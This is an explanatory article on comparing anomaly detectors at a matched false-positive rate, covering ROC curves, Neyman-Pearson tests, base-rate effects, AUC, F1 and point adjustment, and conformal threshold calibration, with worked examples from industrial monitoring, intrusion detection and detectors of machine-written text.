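# Comparing anomaly detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

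## What does it mean to compare anomaly detectors at the same false-positive rate?

An anomaly detector picks out unusual cases from many ordinary ones, such as a failing pump among healthy pumps, a break-in among routine logins, or an invented reference in a bibliography. Most detectors give each case an anomaly score, with higher scores for more anomalous cases, and raise an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a detector find more anomalies but also raise more false alarms, so a claim such as "this detector finds 80% of faults" means little unless we know how many false alarms it raised. To compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, we set each one's threshold so that it flags the same fraction of normal cases, then measure which detector finds the most anomalies.

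### The basic quantities

Suppose a vibration monitor on a pump gives each one-minute recording a score from 0 to 100, and the operator sets the alarm threshold at 70. A recording of the healthy pump is a negative, a case without an anomaly (some studies say "normal case" or "control"). The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that raise an alarm, so if 20 of 1,000 healthy recordings score above 70, it is 2%. The detection rate is the share of true anomalies that raise an alarm. If 35 of 50 recordings of a worn bearing score above 70, it is 70%. Other fields call the detection rate the true-positive rate, recall, sensitivity or power.

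The pair (2%, 70%) is the monitor's operating point at that threshold. At a threshold of 60, the same monitor might flag 50 healthy recordings and 41 faulty ones, which puts it at (5%, 82%). The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from (0%, 0%), where nothing raises an alarm, to (100%, 100%), where everything does. A monitor that raised alarms at random would have its operating points on the diagonal between those two corners.

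On a finite test set, the ROC curve is a staircase, because the false-positive rate jumps each time the threshold passes the score of another negative. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and a real sodium test loop. He took each detection rate from the last corner of the staircase within the allowed false-positive rate. Plotting software draws a sloping line between two corners, but no threshold produces the rates along that line.

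### Two detectors, two operating points

Suppose detector 1 finds 80% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 8%, and detector 2, from a different publication, finds 60% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detector 1 has the higher detection rate, but it was allowed eight times the rate of false alarms, so these figures alone don't show which detector is better.

The two operating points alone don't show which detector is better. Detector 2 would find at least 60% of anomalies at the looser false-positive rate of 8%, and detector 1 would find at most 80% at the stricter rate of 1%, so either could be better. Ranking them requires an assumption about the scores. The simplest is that each detector's scores follow one normal distribution among negatives and another among anomalies, with the same standard deviation.

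Under that assumption, each detector can be described by the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. For detector 1, 8% of negatives exceed the threshold, so the threshold lies 1.41 standard deviations above the negatives' mean. Since 80% of anomalies also exceed it, the anomalies' mean lies another 0.84 above the threshold, for a total distance of about 2.25. The same steps for detector 2 give 2.33 plus 0.25, or about 2.58, so detector 2 separates the two groups better. Moving each detector's threshold to match the other's false-positive rate gives the missing detection rates.

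| | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 8% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | about 47% (calculated) | 80% (reported) |
| Detector 2 | 60% (reported) | about 88% (calculated) |

Detector 2's detection rate is about 13 percentage points higher at the strict false-positive rate and 8 points higher at the loose one, although its published detection rate was the lower of the two.

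The result depends heavily on the assumption that anomaly scores are spread as widely as the scores of negatives. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) gives the general formula for normally distributed scores, which allows the two spreads to differ. Suppose detector 2's anomaly scores spread twice as widely as the scores of its negatives, while it still finds 60% of anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate. The formula then gives it only about 76% at 8%, behind detector 1's 80%. The two ROC curves cross, so the ranking depends on the false-positive rate. The calculation shows how badly raw detection rates can mislead, but it can't replace running both detectors at the false-positive rate that matters.

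*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product for language models, warns that competitors publish their results at very different operating points. Where a competitor gave its false-positive rate on a dataset, the evaluators adjusted their own product's threshold to match that rate and scored the product again. When a competitor gave no rate, they assumed 1% and marked the entry, because no one outside that company could tell what rate would be a true match.

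### The formal problem

For a tolerated false-positive rate α, the task is to choose a score s and a threshold τ that

maximise P(s(x) > τ, given that x is an anomaly)

subject to P(s(x) > τ, given that x is a negative) ≤ α.

Ye and colleagues define the optimal anomaly detector in this way, but the problem is much older than machine learning. In 1933 Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for rules that would reject a true hypothesis no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and would reject a false one as often as possible. In anomaly detection, the hypothesis is "this case is ordinary", and rejecting it means raising an alarm. Rejecting a true hypothesis is a false alarm, and accepting a false one is a missed anomaly. Neyman and Pearson compared these errors to a court convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty, and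 they left the balance between them to the investigator. Once someone has fixed the probability of a false alarm, their mathematics identifies which cases should raise an alarm to catch the most anomalies at that probability.

The best rule raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff set by α. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a case like this among anomalies divided by the probability of seeing it among negatives.

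Cosma Shalizi's note *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) explains the use of the ratio as a trade-off. Adding a kind of case to the alarm set catches the anomalies of that kind but also raises false alarms on the negatives of that kind. Suppose readings of type A make up 1% of negatives and 30% of anomalies, while readings of type B make up 1% of negatives and 5% of anomalies. Flagging either type uses the same share of the false-positive allowance, but flagging type A catches six times as many anomalies. Readings of type C are rarer still, at 0.1% of negatives, but they also make up only 0.1% of anomalies, so flagging them does no better than flagging cases at random, however odd they look.

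The proof uses a similar swap. Any rival rule with the same false-positive rate as the likelihood-ratio rule finds the same anomalies among the cases that both rules flag. Because both rules flag the same share of negatives overall, the cases flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule contain the same share of negatives as the cases flagged only by the rival. But the likelihood ratio is above the cutoff for every case in the first group and at or below it for every case in the second, so the first group contains at least as many of the anomalies. The rival therefore finds no more anomalies than the likelihood-ratio rule.

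All this requires knowing the distributions of both normal records and anomalies. Normal operation usually supplies enough records to estimate the first. Anomalies are scarce, and nobody can list in advance the forms they will take, so *Online Multivariate Anomaly Detection and Localization for High-dimensional Settings* (2019) calls estimating their distribution intractable. More data alone would not solve the problem. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), which deals with searches for unknown particles in physics, points out that the Neyman-Pearson result covers one fully specified alternative. When the anomaly could be any of many things, no single detector is the most powerful against all of them. Neyman and Pearson had already found this in a simple case. If a mean may have shifted either up or down, the best alarm set for an upward shift is at the opposite end of the scale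 from the best set for a downward shift.

In Blakely's sodium loop, for example, one of the simulated attacks pinned sensors at a fixed value. A detector that scores how fast readings change ranked the pinned sensors as less suspicious than healthy ones, because a healthy sensor always carries some noise. A detector that compares levels separated the pinned sensors from the healthy ones perfectly, but the change-based detector was perfect on four other kinds of attack.

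One way around this difficulty is to assume a distribution for the anomalies. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) assumes they are spread evenly over the whole space of possible cases. The likelihood ratio then depends only on how rare a case is among negatives, so flagging the rarest cases is the most powerful test. If anomalies gather where negatives are common, the assumption fails and the test is no longer guaranteed to be the most powerful. Another way is to train on whatever labelled anomalies are available. Ye and colleagues found that this improved detection of some anomalies and worsened it for others, compared with training on normal data alone. The best detector for a real task can therefore seldom be identified from theory, and people have to test the candidates on the kinds of anomalies they care about.

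### Why the tolerated rate is usually small

When anomalies are rare, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 100 of a million cases are anomalies. The detector raises about 10,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 cases, so even if it finds all 100 anomalies, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes more than 800 hours. The next table shows how far the false-positive rate has to fall before the alarms of a detector that finds every anomaly become worth reading.

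| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% |

At their published operating points, detector 1 would find 80 anomalies here and raise about 80,000 false alarms, while detector 2 would find 60 and raise about 10,000.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this calculation for computer security. He assumed a small site that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching ten records, so 20 records in a million are intrusive. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are true. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers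 it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. The false-positive rate therefore limits the share of true alarms far more than the detection rate does. Axelsson did not test his belief that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms that were usually false, but the arithmetic holds for any problem with similar proportions.

A detector that scores often also needs a low false-positive rate. Most of Blakely's detectors gave a score every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-positive rate of 1% would then mean about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% would mean about three, which is why he reported results chiefly at 0.1%. One detector scored about a twentieth as often as the others, so it gave fewer false alarms at the same false-positive rate.

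### The false-positive rate and the share of alarms that are false

The calculations above involve two quantities that are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that raise an alarm, and the other is the share of alarms that are false. "False alarm rate" can mean either one. Axelsson defines it as the false-positive rate but then, in a passage about 100 alarms, half of them false, uses it for the share of alarms that are false.

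Only the share of alarms that are false depends on how common anomalies are. To compute the false-positive rate one looks at negatives alone, so adding anomalies to the pool changes nothing. The detection rate likewise involves anomalies alone. The alarms, however, come from both groups, and their make-up shifts with the sizes of the groups. Writing π for the proportion of anomalies, D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

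share of alarms that are true = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

and the share that are false is whatever remains. Detector 2, at 60% and 1%, has 60 true alarms against some 10,000 false ones when a million cases hold 100 anomalies. If they held 100,000 anomalies, it would have 60,000 true alarms against 9,000 false ones, and 87% of its alarms would be true. Nothing about the detector has changed.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector, with a false-positive rate of 36.1%, on three pools of financial market events. For Federal Reserve meetings, every case was a true event, so every alarm was true. For US jobs reports, 82% of cases and 91% of alarms were true events. For consumer-price releases, those shares were only 10.5% and 18%. Averaging the results from the first two pools would have suggested that about 95% of alarms in the third would be true, while the formula predicted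 17.7%. The detector's high false-positive rate did little harm where true events were common, so a low rate is necessary only when anomalies are rare.

The ratio of true alarms to false ones is π/(1 − π) times D/F. How common anomalies are affects only the first factor, and the choice of detector affects only the second. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives figures for a monitor that looks for hijacked AI agents. When 2% of the agents' runs were under attack, 7.6% of its alerts were true. At one attack in a thousand runs, the calculated share was 0.4%. Both figures imply a D/F of about 4.

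*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, shows that a model can have a high detection rate and still be wrong about most of what it flags if the false-positive rate isn't controlled. With 2% of references bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged were sound. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad references, but under 3% of their flags were correct, which implies that they also flagged more than half of the sound references.

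When all detectors have the same false-positive rate F, ranking them by D/F gives the same order as ranking them by detection rate D. The detector that finds more anomalies then also has a larger share of its alarms correct, whether anomalies are one case in ten or one in a million, provided that the negatives and anomalies in use resemble those in the test.

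## Why not rank detectors by AUC, F1 or their default thresholds?

Many published comparisons of anomaly detectors do not fix a false-positive rate. The most widely used measure in the field is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023). Other comparisons report an F1 score or run each detector at its default threshold. Any of these methods can rank the wrong detector first for someone who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

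### What each measure holds fixed

AUC is the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

False-positive rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the range that AUC covers, so a detector's performance there can change its AUC by at most 0.01. Specialists told Škvára and colleagues that antivirus software can tolerate a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 or less. Performance in that region can change AUC by at most 0.0001.

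Partial AUC up to a rate α is the area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0 and α. Dividing it by α gives the average detection rate over that range, so a perfect detector scores 1. The detection rate at α is a single point on the curve. To find the false-positive rate at 95% detection, the evaluator lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of anomalies, then measures the fraction of negatives that raise an alarm. Lower is better, and random scores give 95%.

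F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of alarms that are true. With π, D and F as in the earlier formula for that share,

F1 = 2πD / (πD + π + (1 − π)F).

Evaluators often report F1 at the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test data. This fixes neither D nor F, so each detector ends up with its own false-positive rate.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose two detectors, P and Q, produce normally distributed scores for both negatives and anomalies. For negatives, both detectors' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For anomalies, P's scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while Q's have mean 3 and standard deviation 3, so Q gives many anomalies extreme scores but gives some very low ones. The AUC is then Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for anomalies and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the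 standard normal. This is 0.92 for P and 0.83 for Q.

Now suppose the tolerated false-positive rate is 0.1%, which puts both thresholds at 3.09. For P, this is 1.09 standard deviations above the anomalies' mean, so only 14% of anomalies exceed it. For Q, it is almost exactly at the anomalies' mean, and 49% exceed it. Q therefore finds more than three times as many anomalies as P, despite its much lower AUC.

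The two ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of 6.7%, where both detectors find 69% of anomalies. Q finds more anomalies below that rate, and P finds more above it.

| Measure | Held fixed | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | nothing | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Partial AUC up to 5% | the highest false-positive rate allowed | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | false-positive rate | 14% | 49% |
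| Detection rate at 1% false positives | false-positive rate | 37% | 59% |
| Detection rate at 10% false positives | false-positive rate | 76% | 72% |
| False-positive rate at 95% detection (lower is better) | detection rate | 36% | 97% |
| Best F1, half of cases anomalous | neither rate | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Best F1, 1% of cases anomalous | neither rate | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The false-positive rate at 95% detection makes Q look worse than random guessing. About 16% of Q's anomalies score below the average negative, and reaching 95% detection means catching most of those too. The measure mostly reflects how a detector scores the hardest anomalies, which is important if missing one would be a disaster but not if the operator could never deal with so many alarms.

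The ranking of P and Q by best F1 changes with the proportion of anomalies in the test set, even though the detectors stay the same. When 1% of cases are anomalous, P reaches its best F1 at a false-positive rate of about 0.7% and Q at about 0.09%. P therefore raises nearly eight times as many false alarms as Q in this comparison, which the F1 scores alone don't show.

### How much the wrong measure costs on real data

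P and Q are invented, and curves that cross this badly may be uncommon. Škvára and colleagues tried to measure how serious the problem is, using four standard detectors. Two of them compare a case with its neighbours. K-nearest neighbours uses the distance to them, and local outlier factor compares how densely packed the case and its neighbours are. Isolation forest counts the random cuts needed to separate a case from the rest, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal data. Varying the detectors' settings gave 42 configurations.

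The data came from 36 public datasets. Many had several classes, so the researchers treated the largest class as normal and each other class in turn as the anomalies. This produced 172 benchmark datasets. They trained on 80% of the normal cases, tested on the remaining normal cases and the anomalies, and repeated this for ten random splits.

They then checked how far the measures agreed, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the configurations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. AUC had a correlation of 0.65 with the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and partial AUC up to a 5% false-positive rate had a correlation of 0.82. The detection rate at 5% had a correlation of only 0.67 with the detection rate at 1%, so it was hardly a better guide to performance at 1% than AUC was.

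For each measure, Škvára and colleagues picked the configuration that scored best on it and calculated how far that configuration fell short of the best available on another measure. The next table gives the average shortfall in the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, as a share of the best attainable value. "Contaminated" means that the supposedly normal training data contained anomalies, at a rate of 5%.

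| Measure used to choose | Loss, clean training data | Loss, contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Detection rate at 5% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Partial AUC up to 5% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Partial AUC up to 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that AUC seems to be the worst choice, excluding F1 and a measure based on the volume of the detector's normal region. With clean training data, choosing by the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate lost more than choosing by AUC, both in this table and on average across all the measures. AUC was worst on average only at the 5% contamination level. The evidence is stronger that partial AUC up to a 5% false-positive rate was a good choice for several different targets.

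The losses are also fairly small. Averaged over the datasets, AUC and the detection rates at 1% and 5% all ranked the four detectors in the same order, with k-nearest neighbours first and isolation forest last. The researchers took this to suggest that curves rarely cross badly in practice, though they did not rule it out. They chose configurations on the test data to isolate the effect of the measure, so someone choosing on a separate validation set would lose more.

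Their other finding is harder to deal with because it applies to all these measures, including the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They all need labelled anomalies, and the anomalies available today may not resemble later ones. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, they trained the same one-class support vector machine with two settings and tested it on two classes of anomaly. The first setting had an AUC of 0.87 on the first class and 0.02 on the second, which means it ranked nearly all the second class as more normal than the negatives. The second setting had AUCs of 0.74 and 0.99. Anyone with examples of only the first class would have picked the first setting, which failed almost completely on the second class.

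A measure that doesn't use anomalies can help here. At a given false-positive rate, one can calculate the volume of the space of possible cases that each detector accepts as normal, and prefer the detector that accepts the least. Choosing this way would have given the safer setting. But the volume is hard to estimate when each case has many features. When Škvára and colleagues chose configurations on one class of anomaly and tested them on the others, choosing by volume lost 11.6% of the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate, while choosing by that detection rate itself lost 3.7%. With the data reduced to two dimensions, the losses were about equal, at 4.0% and 4.2%. They conclude that label-based measures are uninformative when the anomalies change. That seems too strong for average losses of this size, but an average can hide a severe loss like the one on the heart recordings.

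### Default thresholds

Running every detector at its default threshold can be unfair even though nobody has tuned anything, because two detectors can use the same number on unrelated scales. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors of machine-written text, in the versions available around the start of 2024, and reported their results on human-written documents at a threshold of 0.5.

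| Detector | Human texts flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Machine texts found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 99.3% | 62.6% |
| LLMDet | 96.0% | 35.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 23.2% | 73.6% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT output | 15.8% | 44.8% |
| RADAR | 3.5% | 70.9% |
| Originality | 0.25% | 85.0% |
| Binoculars | 0.00% | 79.6% |

At a threshold of 0.5, GLTR flags practically everything, so a table of detection rates would almost certainly have put it near the top. Binoculars flags 5% of human texts at a threshold of only about 0.08 to 0.10, so 0.5 is extremely strict for it and probably makes it miss most of what it can detect.

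The paper reports that neural detectors, meaning language models fine-tuned to classify text, frequently had false-positive rates over 10% at common thresholds. In its figures for a threshold of 0.5, only one of the four neural detectors exceeded 10%, the RoBERTa model in the table. The three detectors with the highest rates compute statistics from another model's word probabilities, and those statistics have no natural midpoint at 0.5.

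For their main results, Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human-written texts. A single threshold per detector did not give that rate on every kind of text. RADAR, for example, needed a threshold of 0.016 on recipes and 0.997 on film reviews.

### Best F1 and point adjustment in time series

Time-series detectors usually score every time step, but an anomaly such as a failing valve may last for hundreds of steps. Researchers often evaluate these detectors by trying many thresholds and reporting the best F1. This method chooses the threshold using the test labels, which an operator would not have in advance. Many studies then apply point adjustment, which counts every step of an anomalous segment as found if the detector flags any step in it.

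There is a sensible reason for this, since one alarm during a fault may be enough to send an engineer. But the effect on the score can be very large. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the F1 for the same predictions rises from 0.32 to 0.85, the detection rate from 20% to 79%, and precision from 75% to 92%.

To see why random alarms do so well, suppose 10% of time steps are anomalous, in segments of 100 steps, and a detector flags 3% of all steps at random. Without adjustment, its detection rate is 3%, its precision 10% and its F1 about 0.05. The chance that it misses all 100 steps of a segment is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so with adjustment its detection rate becomes 95%. Precision rises to 78%, because one hit in a segment now counts as 100 true alarms while a false alarm still counts as one, and F1 rises to 0.86.

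Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed that a random score could pass for a state-of-the-art method under point-adjusted F1. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), Kim and colleagues' random score had the highest point-adjusted F1 on most of the benchmark datasets and the lowest unadjusted F1. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced the effect on synthetic data, where random scores reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.891. Kim and colleagues also found that, even without the adjustment, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods. In *Position* (2024), simple baselines such as the reconstruction error from principal component analysis beat more complicated methods on unadjusted F1.

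Researchers have proposed stricter versions of point adjustment. One adjusts only when the detector has flagged at least K% of the segment. In Lyu's test, this cut the random score's F1 to 0.28 or 0.18, depending on K. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another, which counts an anomaly as found only if the alarm comes within the anomaly's first k steps. Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports it alongside plain F1 and a K% version, and warns that it can overestimate performance.

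Fixing the false-positive rate per time step only partly solves the problem if one hit still counts as finding the whole segment. The random detector above has a false-positive rate of 3% and still "finds" 95% of segments. At 0.1%, it would find about 10%. Running random scores at the same rate as a detector shows how much of its result chance could match.

### Three measures, three winners

Even without point adjustment, reasonable measures can disagree about the same scores. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, using a simulated lunar lander steered by a trained AI policy. They introduced nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors and a stuck engine control, and ran 20 episodes of each. They measured AUC, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, and detection delay (the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm).

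On the hardest fault, the lander's motion changed only on steps when the policy fired the main engine. Each measure picked a different detector:

- On AUC, the best was a model that predicts the lander's next state from its current state and action, at 0.636.
- On the false-positive rate at 95% detection, the best was a detector based on statistics of recent time steps. Its rate was 76%, against 88% for the prediction model, although its AUC was only 0.489, slightly worse than random.
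- On delay, the best was a detector that accumulates small deviations over time. It took 146 steps on average and had an AUC of 0.470. The prediction model averaged 334 steps, the value recorded for an episode with no alarm at all.

This was an extreme case. All three detectors were weak on that fault, and on each of the other eight, the detector with the best AUC also had the lowest false-positive rate at 95% detection. Rankings by AUC and by delay differed more often. Across all nine faults, the prediction model had the best average AUC, 0.87 against 0.84 for the time-step statistics, but its average delay was 272 steps against 49.

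Much of that difference probably comes from the thresholds. Mittag and colleagues set the prediction model's threshold at the highest score it gave to held-out normal data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile of their scores on normal data. A detector with a stricter threshold raises its alarm later, or never. Because the detectors ran at different false-positive rates, we can't tell from the delays which would be faster at the same rate.

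### The case for AUC

AUC does have advantages. It doesn't require choosing a false-positive rate, which is useful when a researcher publishes a general-purpose detector without knowing who will use it. A hospital and an antivirus company would tolerate very different numbers of false alarms, so a comparison at 0.1% might be of little use to the hospital. Unlike F1, AUC also doesn't depend on how common anomalies are in the test set.

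AUC also makes better use of a small sample, because it compares every anomaly with every negative. With 1,000 negatives, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows a single false alarm, so the threshold depends on one or two unusual cases and the detection rate can vary a lot between samples. Škvára and colleagues tried weighting the ROC curve towards low false-positive rates. The weighted version had a better theoretical justification than partial AUC up to a 5% false-positive rate, but did slightly worse in their experiments, which they attributed to unstable estimates at the lowest rates.

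AUC can be noisy too if the test contains few separate anomalies, even if each one spans a hundred time steps. Lyu used 250 time series with one anomalous segment each, and checked how often random scores reached at least 90% of the AUC of the best of six real detectors. A single random attempt did so on 4% of the series, the best of ten attempts on 25%, and the best of 41 on 60%.

AUC is most informative when one detector's ROC curve lies above the other's at every false-positive rate, because that detector then has both the higher AUC and the higher detection rate at whatever rate the user chooses. The equal-spread normal model used earlier for detectors 1 and 2 always produces curves like this, so under that model AUC and a fixed-rate comparison always rank the detectors the same way. But a higher AUC doesn't prove that one curve is above the other everywhere, as P and Q show. To check,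 one has to look at the curves, preferably with false-positive rates on a logarithmic scale, since on a linear scale the region below 1% is too narrow to read.

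## How is each threshold set, and does the rate hold on new data?

To compare detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, an evaluator needs to set each detector's threshold so that 1% of negatives score above it. Nobody knows a detector's full distribution of scores on negatives, so the evaluator estimates the threshold from a sample, called the calibration set. The nominal rate is the one the evaluator aims for, and the realised rate is the one the threshold gives on new negatives. In one published comparison, thresholds set for a nominal rate of 0.1% gave realised rates from 0.05% to 16.6%.

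### From a list of scores to a threshold

Suppose the pump monitor from earlier has scored 19 healthy recordings that played no part in building it. In order, the scores are

31, 34, 36, 38, 39, 41, 42, 44, 45, 47, 48, 50, 52, 53, 55, 58, 61, 66, 74.

The operator wants a false-positive rate of 10%. The 19 scores divide the scale into 20 gaps, counting those below 31 and above 74. If the next healthy recording comes from the same source, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20 recordings, so its score is equally likely to fall in any gap. Two of the gaps lie above 66, so a threshold of 66 gives a 10% chance of a false alarm.

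Setting the threshold at the r-th largest of n calibration scores gives an average false-positive rate of r/(n + 1). For a nominal rate α, the evaluator sets r to α(n + 1), rounded down. For a nominal rate of 10%, a common shortcut is to pick the lowest threshold that no more than 10% of the calibration scores exceed. This makes almost no difference with thousands of scores, but with 20 scores it picks the third largest, which has an average rate of 3/21, or 14%.

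A conformal p-value gives the same information for each new case. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study its use in finding outliers. With high scores meaning "more anomalous" (they use the opposite convention), it is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

A recording that scores 70 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A recording that scores 60 has three above it, so its p-value is 0.20. Raising an alarm whenever p is at most 0.10 is the same as using a threshold of 66. With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a nominal rate of 1% needs at least 99 cases and 0.1% needs at least 999. Because p-values depend only on ranks, they also put detectors with unrelated score scales on a common scale.

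### Why the detector must not have seen the calibration cases

A detector usually scores its training cases lower than new normal cases, because fitting places the region of normal cases around the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector is an extreme example. If it scores a stored training case by the distance to the nearest stored case, that nearest case is the training case itself, so the score is zero. A threshold taken from those scores would also be zero, and almost every new case would raise an alarm.

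The effect can be almost as bad in less obvious cases. Suppose a detector estimates the mean and covariance of 50 normally distributed features from 100 negatives. It then scores each case by its squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the case is from the mean relative to the estimated spread. The 100 training negatives average 49.5, and none can score above 98, whatever the data. New negatives from the same source average about 104, with a median of about 100, so even a threshold of 98 would flag more than half of them.

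The usual remedy is to fit the detector on one part of the negatives and set the threshold on the rest. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) add that the scoring rule must stay fixed after training. They warn that some detectors in a popular software library, including COPOD and ECOD, break this condition, so p-values computed from their scores are invalid.

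Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for fitting. One alternative is to divide the negatives into ten groups, fit the detector ten times, and score each group with the version fitted without it. This uses the data more efficiently, but its guarantee isn't equivalent to the exact guarantee of a simple split.

### How far the realised rate can stray

Even with a proper split, the realised rate depends on which negatives land in the calibration set. If the threshold is the r-th largest of n calibration scores, the realised rate is the share of all negatives that score above it. The same share can be computed for every calibration score, and if the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the n shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The realised rate is the r-th smallest of these shares, so it follows a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution, with mean r/(n + 1).

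This holds for any detector because the argument depends only on the ranks of the scores. Bates and colleagues take the result from earlier work, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, had studied how far this kind of method stays valid for a given training set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the distribution is exact when there are no ties. If there are ties, the distribution still bounds how high the realised rate is likely to be.

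The chance that the realised rate exceeds x is the binomial probability that fewer than r of the n calibration scores come from the highest-scoring share x of negatives. In the pump example, with r = 2 and n = 19, the realised rate is above 10% for 42% of possible calibration sets and above 20% for 8% of them.

The relative spread is roughly 1/√r, so it depends mainly on how many calibration scores lie at or above the threshold. The next table shows the range that contains the middle 90% of realised rates.

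| Threshold | Cases needed for a nominal 1% | Cases needed for a nominal 0.1% | Realised rate divided by nominal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 99 | 999 | 0.05 to 3.0 |
| 10th largest | 999 | 9,999 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| 100th largest | 9,999 | 99,999 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Bates and colleagues give similar examples. With 100 calibration cases and a nominal rate of 10%, they note a non-negligible chance that the realised rate exceeds 15% (5.5% by the binomial calculation). With 1,600 cases, that chance is negligible, but at a nominal rate of 1% there is still about a 3% chance that the realised rate exceeds 1.5%.

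So two detectors set to the same nominal rate can have different realised rates. If they use the same calibration set and the same rank r, their realised rates follow the same distribution. But different negatives may score highest on each detector, so one could run at 0.7% and the other at 1.3%.

Measuring the realised rate on test negatives adds a second source of random variation. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) describes the equivalent result for prediction intervals, where the observed count is binomial with a Beta-distributed probability. The binomial variation becomes negligible only with around a million test cases, so results from smaller tests need confidence intervals.

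### Guarantees on average and with high probability

The 10% rate in the pump example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. An "on average" guarantee means only that this average is no higher than the nominal rate. Bates and colleagues imagine a company that buys one expensive set of clean data and uses it for every future decision. If that set gives a threshold that is too low, the company gets too many false alarms for as long as it keeps the threshold, even though other companies with other data would get too few.

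A "with high probability" guarantee covers the individual company. For at least a share 1 − δ of possible calibration sets, the realised rate is at or below the nominal one. Bates and colleagues achieve this by raising the p-values so that the guarantee holds at every nominal rate at once. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 10%, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of about 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so the detector can't raise any alarms at a nominal rate of 0.1%, however extreme the case.

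Someone who has already chosen one rate can use a simpler rule. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, work out the exact probability that each candidate threshold is too low. Counting from the highest score, their rule is to take the largest r for which

Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summing over i from 0 to r − 1.

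The left side is the probability that fewer than r calibration scores come from the top fraction α of negatives. When that happens, the r-th largest score is too low a threshold.

Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets to show why the rule is needed. Each had 1,000 cases, about half of them negatives. Scores had mean 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, with standard deviation 1 in both classes. They first picked the lowest threshold with an observed false-positive rate of at most 5%. The true rate was below 5% in only about half of the datasets. Five-fold cross-validation did no better because it also limited only the observed rate, with no safety margin. With their rule and δ = 5%, the true rate stayed below 5% in at least 95% of datasets.

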